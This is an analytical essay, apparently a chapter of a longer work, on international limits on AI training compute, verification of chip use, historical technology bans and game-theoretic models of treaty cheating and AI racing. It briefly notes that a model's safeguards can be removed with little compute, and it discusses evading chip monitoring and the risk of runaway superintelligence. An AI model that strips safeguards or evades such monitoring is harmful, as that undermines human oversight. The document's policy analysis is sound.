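Aguirre would base an international rule on compute, as would Scher and colleagues. Software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, but Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They would limit compute instead because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

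Their draft, which they presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, sets these limits:

| Compute used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the training and may monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

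In the monitored range, a developer would hand over its code, data and compute estimate before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as best guesses, and they chose a strict upper limit to leave a margin for error. That limit would rule out training any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

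The draft doesn't forbid agents. Companies could keep running existing models, including as agents, as long as inspectors could verify that the chips weren't training new ones. But a tool that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would be illegal even if it never acted. LawZero hopes to eventually build its non-agentic predictor at the scale of the leading models, which would require an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the treaty's technical body considers safe.

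To enforce the limits, each country would register every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, it would move these chips into declared sites and submit a list of their locations, types and quantities. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to use them remotely. Moving registered chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

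The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. The technical body would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

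Verifying these research limits would mean interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. That is few enough to track, but a handful of people could develop an entirely different approach to AI on ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be much harder to detect.

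A country that suspected secret work elsewhere could request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would need consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is probably the draft's weakest provision, because those two countries are best placed to run a large secret project. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence agencies to watch the other, and on whistleblowers, who would receive legal protection and offers of asylum.

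If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a dangerous project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues state this threat openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its registered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment.

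Aguirre also proposes a hard limit on training compute, which at least the United States and China would have to agree to. He would add a limit on how fast a trained AI system can run. This matters for agents because people have little chance to intervene in something that works hundreds of times faster than they do. The draft treaty would restrict chip speed only where this helped inspectors distinguish permitted use from prohibited training or other banned work.

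Aguirre calls compute limits a blunt instrument. Unless they were very low, they probably wouldn't prevent AI from becoming capable enough to cause severe disruption. He therefore relies on them mainly to stop runaway superintelligence, and on liability and regulation for less extreme systems.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as researchers find ways to get more from each operation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years a limit of C allows as much as this amount of compute would have at the start:

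effective limit = C × r^t

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year (r ≈ 3). After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what initially took 81 times as much compute, or 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is within the range Aguirre gives for training models such as the GPT series. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the multiple would be almost 1,300. The table also includes a rate of 2.5, which Aguirre cites for image recognition.

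| Yearly improvement | Gain after one year | Gain after two years | Gain after four years | Limit needed after four years to offset the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 6.3 | 39 | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 81 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 1,296 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but it would soon have to monitor much smaller machines. With threefold progress each year, a cluster of 16 H100s could do after one year what 48 could do at the start. To offset this, the body would have to reduce the largest unregistered cluster allowed from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

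Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could come with little warning.

The draft restricts research as well as compute because research lets the same compute do more each year. Suppose the restrictions reduced yearly improvement from threefold to 20%. The same compute would then do only about twice as much after four years, but 38 times as much after twenty. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so even slow improvement would force repeated cuts to the compute limit.

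The historical rate may overstate the problem, since researchers would lose much of their funding and the large experiments they now use to test ideas. But some improvements need no training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC Prize's tests when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning. The draft would have the technical body look for new ways of getting more from old models, but it has no simple number it could use to limit them.

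### Finding chips and checking their use

Governments already had some of the means to verify a compute limit in 2025, but nobody had combined them into a working system.

| Method | What it could show or prevent | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip production and sales | Where new chips go | Export controls exist; complete tracking is a proposal |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Available to intelligence agencies |
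| Inspectors and cameras on site | Whether registered chips are present and switched off | Routine at nuclear sites; a proposal for AI |
| Slow connections between chips | Would allow use of a model but not large-scale training | Technically possible; a proposal as a treaty rule |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether an operator described it truthfully | A proposal |
| Security features inside chips | Location, connections and amount of computing | Common in phones; not yet robust enough for AI treaties |

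New chips are probably the easiest to track. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory that AI chips use. But China is building its own supply chain, and tracking new chips would not cover those already sold.

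Existing chips are harder to find in small numbers. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Police and regulators could narrow the search using sales records and interviews with technicians, provided their government wanted them to succeed.

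Monitoring under the draft treaty could probably detect an attempt to train a much larger model, but not every run slightly above the limit. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would need only 12 days, and nobody can be sure of finding a site that small. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about four months, so intelligence agencies would have a much better chance of finding it. Algorithmic progress would make the smaller runs more dangerous each year.

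Chips could also have monitoring and controls built in. Aguirre describes a location check based on the speed of light. If a chip responds to a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than about 150 kilometres from the sender, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. Another feature would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used to make a model.

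Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that verification would need the cooperation of only a few large companies. Scher and colleagues think owners could bypass the security of current chips, and cite an estimate that features able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Aguirre's version might be enough for a company that depends on NVIDIA for new chips, but a government with skilled engineers and its own chip factories would be much harder to stop. Until better chips are available, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors at the sites and switch off any hardware they couldn't verify.

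Inspectors would also have to determine what the chips were being used for. With 2025 methods, training required far faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so linking chips with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. This check would fail if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, which is another reason the draft restricts such research.

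The draft's focus on training also assumes that existing models can't do much to create better ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought they still couldn't. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. If he is right, verifying that nobody is training a large model is no longer enough. Inspectors would also need to know whether permitted models were doing prohibited research, which Scher and colleagues accept would require more invasive controls. Compute limits were supposed to avoid this difficulty, which inspectors would also face under a direct ban on agents.

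### Models already released

No treaty can recall a model whose weights are public, because people already have copies. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly available. They consider it impossible to stop people from using the open ones, so their draft limits only how much more anyone can train those models.

That limit is 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would take about ten weeks to reach. It could stop a company from greatly improving an old model by training it at length to act as an agent, but not from making smaller changes. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute, as Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed with Llama 2. Connecting a model to other software so that it can act as an agent may need no training.

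The limit on unregistered clusters gives some protection, because large models need a lot of memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold a model of more than a trillion parameters at one byte each. Somebody with that equipment could legally run a powerful open model without telling anyone, but would have far less computing power than a registered data centre. A treaty could therefore limit the scale of such use more easily than it could prevent it. It also could not control any powerful model that developers released before it took effect, so delay would hurt supporters of a ban.

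### Who would control the exceptions?

Ball's other main objection is that a ban would concentrate power. He argues that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If only an approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, could do that research, it would have a monopoly, which he also considers dangerous. Scher and colleagues would let no one build superintelligence during the halt, but they suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be a globally monitored development project, which is close to what Ball fears.

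Their draft would let the United States and China amend the treaty by themselves, veto the technical body's decisions and choose whether to admit other countries to the council. Countries that did not join the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control of AI hardware and the power to track researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave it under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They also propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards.

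This reply persuades only someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive fairly soon. Ball thinks the dangers Tegmark describes are less likely than Tegmark does, so in his view the treaty would be certain to concentrate power, in order to prevent a concentration of power that will probably never happen. Better design could reduce his worry somewhat. Aguirre suggests that a chip's licence could require approval from several authorities, so that no single government could switch it off or keep it running. He also proposes that chips report only how much computing they did, without revealing anyone's data. Even so, he admits that within a country his plan looks a lot like nationalising computation.

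Ball also expects people threatened by AI in their jobs or businesses to use any broad regulator to block useful technology. A compute limit would be harder to misuse this way than Tegmark's safety standards, since officials only have to count operations. But Scher and colleagues would also let officials decide which training methods to approve, which research to forbid and which projects to exempt. A company that wanted to train a large medical model, or to stop a competitor from training one, would lobby over those decisions.

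## Have earlier bans on technologies held?

Some government bans on dangerous or profitable technologies have held almost completely, but a country that had joined one ban secretly ran a huge weapons programme for nearly twenty years. How well a ban held depended largely on how valuable the technology was, how many countries or companies could make it, whether others could detect a breach, and whether a substitute could do the same job.

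### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament. Its other members promise not to acquire any. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today.

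The four nuclear-armed countries beyond the original five either never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or left it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested bombs, and Israel almost certainly has them, though it has never confirmed this. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. South Africa built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

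Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check it. The inspectors have been better at catching false declarations than at finding secret sites. In 1992, their samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times, although it had admitted to doing so only once. But before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly inspected parts of Iraq's Tuwaitha complex without discovering that scientists in other buildings there were working towards a bomb. Governments responded in 1997 with rules that give inspectors access to more places. Even so, it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

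Dozens of countries could probably have built nuclear weapons, and few things are more valuable to a threatened government. Most had an acceptable substitute, because the United States or the Soviet Union promised to defend them. Making the material for a bomb also takes large, specialised plants, which intelligence agencies can look for. A limit on AI training might have the same advantage, because training needs big data centres. However, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the leading countries to give up the weapons they already had, whereas a ban on highly capable agents would have to stop the leaders first.

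The treaty is also under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome (Kimball, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to passages about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. The conference's president called the result "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). But the treaty still binds its members, and none has left since North Korea.

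### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or store biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. The United States had abandoned its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

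In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

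Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991. A country that complies with a treaty without inspections has no good way to prove it. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets.

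The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and its members have destroyed far more weapons under it than under any other arms treaty. Eight members declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Chemical weapons were probably easier to give up than nuclear ones because soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, and an army with modern explosives seldom needs gas.

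Syria's government still found chemical weapons useful against people who had no protection. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later held its forces responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and one with chlorine in Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people. Syria had evidently not declared everything. No treaty could have removed its chlorine, because cities use it to purify water. A rule against dangerous uses of AI would face the same difficulty, because millions of people use general models for ordinary work.

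The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country. No member did so in the convention's first 28 years. Accusing another government is politically risky, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on challenge inspections, so its enforcement may depend more on members' willingness to demand them than on their right to do so.

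### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a ban on a profitable product. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, but the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the protocol in 1987 and tightened it several times. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

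DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made about a quarter of the world's supply and had long opposed regulation, but it changed its position in 1986. Its chemists could make substitutes, but these cost more, so customers wouldn't switch while competitors were still selling CFCs. AI companies now similarly say that acting alone puts them at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol solved DuPont's problem by limiting its competitors too. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 a fund paid poorer countries to convert their factories.

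Some producers eventually broke the ban on CFC-11, which factories had used to make foam. Production was supposed to have ended everywhere by 2010, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since about 2012. A year later, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase, or perhaps slightly more, to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

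A substantial breach therefore went unnoticed for about six years but was then corrected quickly. Anyone with good instruments can detect the gas without needing permission, because it spreads through the whole atmosphere. Training an AI model uses electricity and gives off heat, but it leaves no trace that a neighbouring country can sample years later.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

Human cloning shows how long a weak rule can last when few people want to break it. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned cloning people. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, but its declaration isn't binding. No one has produced a confirmed human clone. The method is very inefficient. Chinese researchers, who announced the first monkeys cloned this way in 2018, implanted 79 embryos in surrogate mothers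 to get two healthy babies. Infertile couples have better options, so the bans have faced little pressure.

Editing an embryo's genes might spare a child, and that child's descendants, a serious inherited disease. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to keep it from passing to a child. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. A third edited child had been born by December 2019, when a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000).

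The restrictions partly held. Chinese guidelines already forbade the experiment, but they carried no serious penalty, and a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment ignored them. The experiment became public only after the births, when a journalist discovered the trial's records and He published videos about it. But his example didn't start a race. China made such experiments a crime in 2021, and a survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited them.

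Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one instead of editing. The temptation to edit would grow if editing became safe and could improve traits that testing can't. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the American company Preventive had already raised $30 million from investors to research embryo editing.

### What the European Union already forbids

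The EU's AI Act has banned eight AI practices since February 2, 2025. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm, or to exploit weaknesses such as age or disability. They may not build face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, use biometric data to sort people by traits such as religion, or, with a few exceptions, read employees' and students' emotions. The Act also bans social scoring and predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, and it restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

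These rules govern what people do with AI, not how capable or autonomous it is. An agent that runs a business without supervision is legal as long as it avoids the forbidden practices. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, where governments have the strongest reasons to want dangerous systems.

From December 2, 2026, the Act also bans systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A company breaks the rule only if such images are the system's intended purpose or an outcome that the company could reasonably foresee and that users can reproduce, so someone misusing a general image model isn't enough to put its supplier in breach. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree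 ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the agreement lawmakers reached in May also covered systems sold without reasonable safety measures and people who use a system to make such images.

Lawmakers moved quickly on the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that it wasn't in the European Commission's original proposal and first appeared in the position that member governments adopted in March 2026. It applied less than nine months later. The same law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which companies use for tasks such as hiring and lending. Legislators thus readily banned products that almost nobody would publicly defend, but delayed rules that would burden valuable ones. An agent that saves a company money is also a valuable product.

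It is too early to tell how well the new ban works. Shared images can reveal a breach, but anyone can run an open image model at home and keep the results private. The ban will probably work best against apps that advertise and take payments.

### Autonomous weapons

The dispute over lethal autonomous weapons is the closest existing case to a ban on agents, because it concerns machines that act without a person's approval. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus. Amnesty International UK reported that the December 2021 review conference failed to reach agreement after opposition from Russia and the United States.

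Negotiators have made progress on defining lethal autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This makes it an agent AI, although its goal may be narrow. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to their chairman's summary in an unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires human judgement and control to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, and it lists measures to reduce risk and hold people responsible.

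Consensus required concessions. Austria complained in the same session that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons, but said each country should decide how, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If every government can define control for itself, one might require approval of each strike and another only an off switch. The same problem arises with agents in business, as we saw in the difference between an "approver" and an "observer".

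The review conference took place in Geneva from November 16 to 21. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning. Members agreed only to spend two more years developing an "instrument". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether it should be binding, so a treaty remains possible, though the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

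Activists say that drones able to strike targets by themselves have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Remotely piloted drones are a worse substitute just where armies most need one, because they can't keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio link, as autonomous drones can. Breaches of a ban would also be very hard to prove, because a software change could let the same drone strike without a soldier's approval.

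Supporters could leave the consensus system and write a treaty among willing countries, as others did for landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, and the landmine trade almost disappeared, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the strongest military powers can still reduce harm, but a similar treaty on the most capable AI would leave out the countries most likely to build it.

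### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

Restraint can also happen without a treaty. AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, looks for cases in which someone could expect to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has investigated three such cases in detail, and *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes what its researchers learned.

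Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts estimates its potential benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran none until several vaccines had gained approval.

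AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its reputation, and perhaps its business. Regulators also tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Limits on use can slow development too. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until opposition and regulation interrupted the trend around 1970. Banning the sale of AI agents might similarly deprive developers of the revenue and experience they need to improve the technology, although a company could still do a lot of dangerous research in private.

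Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years. Governments may break norms in secret too. AI Impacts' best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme.

The main objection to such lists is that they pick technologies of doubtful value, at least to those who could have built them. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. If a technology would bring society $1 trillion but a company could keep only 1% of that, the company would gain $10 billion by building it. Pfizer wouldn't have earned most of the value of ending the pandemic sooner, and a company that made the weather cooler couldn't charge everyone who benefited. AI companies can charge for each hour an agent works, so they should find it much harder to hold back.

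The group's selection of cases is also a problem, because the group searches for technologies that people seem to have resisted and doesn't count those that people feared but built anyway. The collection can therefore show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds a longer list of plausible examples, from airships to nuclear explosions in construction. The group hasn't investigated these, and airships probably disappeared mainly because aeroplanes were better.

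The objection also doesn't explain every case. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and electricity companies could have kept some of that money. Companies were already making money from CFCs when governments banned them. Restraint can also be a mistake. AI Impacts thinks the public is badly wrong to support the current nuclear safety rules. A ban on agents could likewise hold for decades and still do more harm than good.

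### How AI agents compare

The table applies the four questions to each case. The entries for agents assume a ban that covers highly capable general systems but allows tools and narrow agents.

| Case | Value of what the rule forbids | Who could make it | Could others see a breach? | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high for threatened countries | Dozens of countries | Often, but sometimes late | Protection by an ally | Nine nuclear powers |
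| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Many countries | Rarely | Nuclear or conventional weapons | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Low for modern armies | Many countries | Stockpiles often; small amounts rarely | Conventional weapons | Declared stocks destroyed; attacks in Syria |
| CFCs | Moderate | Several large producers at first | Yes, in the atmosphere | Other chemicals | About 99% phased out |
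| Human cloning | Low | Few laboratories | Probably only after a birth | Fertility treatment | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Low now, possibly high later | Many laboratories | Probably only after a birth | Embryo testing | Three known children from one team |
| AI practices banned in the EU | Mostly low or moderate | Many companies and individuals | In public products, but rarely in private | Lawful AI products | Too early to judge |
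| Autonomous weapons | High | Many countries | Rarely | Remotely piloted weapons | No binding ban |
| Highly capable AI agents | Very high | Few companies at the frontier; many people once weights are public | Large training runs probably; use rarely | Tools and narrow agents, for part of the work | No ban yet |

Agents share some of the features that helped other bans succeed. Few companies can train the most capable models, much as few companies made CFCs in the 1980s, and a large data centre is at least as easy to find as a uranium enrichment plant. Tools could replace agents in much scientific and medical work. A limit on new frontier training would therefore be reasonably similar to the nuclear treaty, provided the leading countries accept it.

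A ban on using existing models as agents looks more like the rules on biological and autonomous weapons. Breaches would be easy to hide, the equipment would have lawful uses, and cheating could bring a large advantage. Tool AI is also weakest as a substitute where speed matters most, as in trading or war.

The harm a single breach can do may matter more than any of these features. The ozone layer could survive several years of illegal CFC-11 because the damage depended on the total amount. AI Impacts warns that one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban as effective as the rules on nuclear power still wouldn't be enough. If the danger instead grows with the number of agents in use, a ban that some people break could still prevent most of the harm.

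## Would governments keep to a ban on AI?

Governments would first have to agree to a ban on highly capable agents, then comply without being sure that their rivals were complying too. Whether they would comply depends largely on how much they expect to gain by building such agents alone and how dangerous they think that would be.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries have agreed not to build superintelligence. If both comply, each gets an outcome worth 1. A country that secretly builds alone gets 1.5, because it gains an economic and military lead, and the country left behind gets 0.7. If both build, neither gains a lead and each gets 1. A catastrophe leaves both with 0.

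These values are invented, and the example assumes the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country builds or both do. At a 20% risk, building alone is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 on average. The table gives the other averages.

| What the country and its rival do | Value at 20% risk | Value at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 1 | 1 |
| The country builds, its rival complies | 1.2 | 0.9 |
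| Both build | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The country complies, its rival builds | 0.56 | 0.42 |

At a 20% risk, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival complies with the ban, a country gets 1.2 by building and 1 by complying. If the rival builds, the country gets 0.8 by building and 0.56 by complying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries build and get 0.8 each, although each would get 1 if both complied.

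At a 40% risk, building alone is worth 0.9, less than the 1 a country gets if both sides comply, so a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. The same is true at any risk above one in three. But a country that expects its rival to cheat should still build, because building is then worth 0.6 and complying only 0.42. At a 40% risk, it should comply only if it thinks the rival is at least 64% likely to do the same. Inspections that give each side that much confidence can therefore hold an agreement together even without punishment.

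Below that level, an agreement needs penalties. Cheating gains a country 0.2 at a 20% risk, so an expected penalty above 0.2 outweighs the gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The penalty therefore has to be larger than 0.4 if inspectors would catch half of all violations, and larger than 2 if they would catch one in ten. A penalty of 2 is more than a country could gain from cheating with complete success. For a country convinced that its rival is already cheating, the expected penalty has to be slightly larger, above 0.24.

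Whether a country would gain by cheating depends heavily on the value of building alone. If that value were 3 instead of 1.5, a country would gain by cheating at any risk below 67%. But Jones's formula with γ = 2 caps the value of wealth, so a country that wanted only wealth would gain by cheating only if the risk were below about 14%. Governments also want military power, and there is no reason to think its value is capped in the same way.

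The example leaves out several things that would make an agreement harder to keep. Nobody knows the true risk, and a government that puts it at 10% will be tempted by a gamble that its rival considers reckless. The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker, whereas a president may want an AI boom before an election and companies will lobby for one. But the countries in the example choose only once, while real governments deal with each other for decades and can punish a cheat by cutting trade or resuming their own projects. That usually makes cooperation easier, though it would help less if superintelligence gave the winner such a large lead that nobody could punish it afterwards.

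### Cutting corners in a race

Racing may also increase the risk of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which varies at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

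A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

s = μ / (n × e)

When two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. Either halving the enmity between two teams or doubling μ, which makes skill matter more than haste, reduces the chance to zero.

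Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. The average lead between two teams is a third when μ is 1, so for bitter enemies the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The risk rises because teams that know they are almost level can be sure that a small cut in safety would decide the race, which they couldn't tell if they didn't know where they stood.

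But full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With e = 0.5, the same assumptions give a 42% risk if everyone knows everything, 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and no risk if the teams know nothing. Companies and governments already know a good deal about their own models, so more openness could reduce the danger.

The finding is also not an argument against inspections. A treaty's inspectors would show whether a rival is building at all, and the model doesn't cover that information because its teams can't choose to stay out of the race. The finding applies better to two countries that compare how good their latest AI systems are while both continue to build.

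### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrent that does not require a treaty or trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres.

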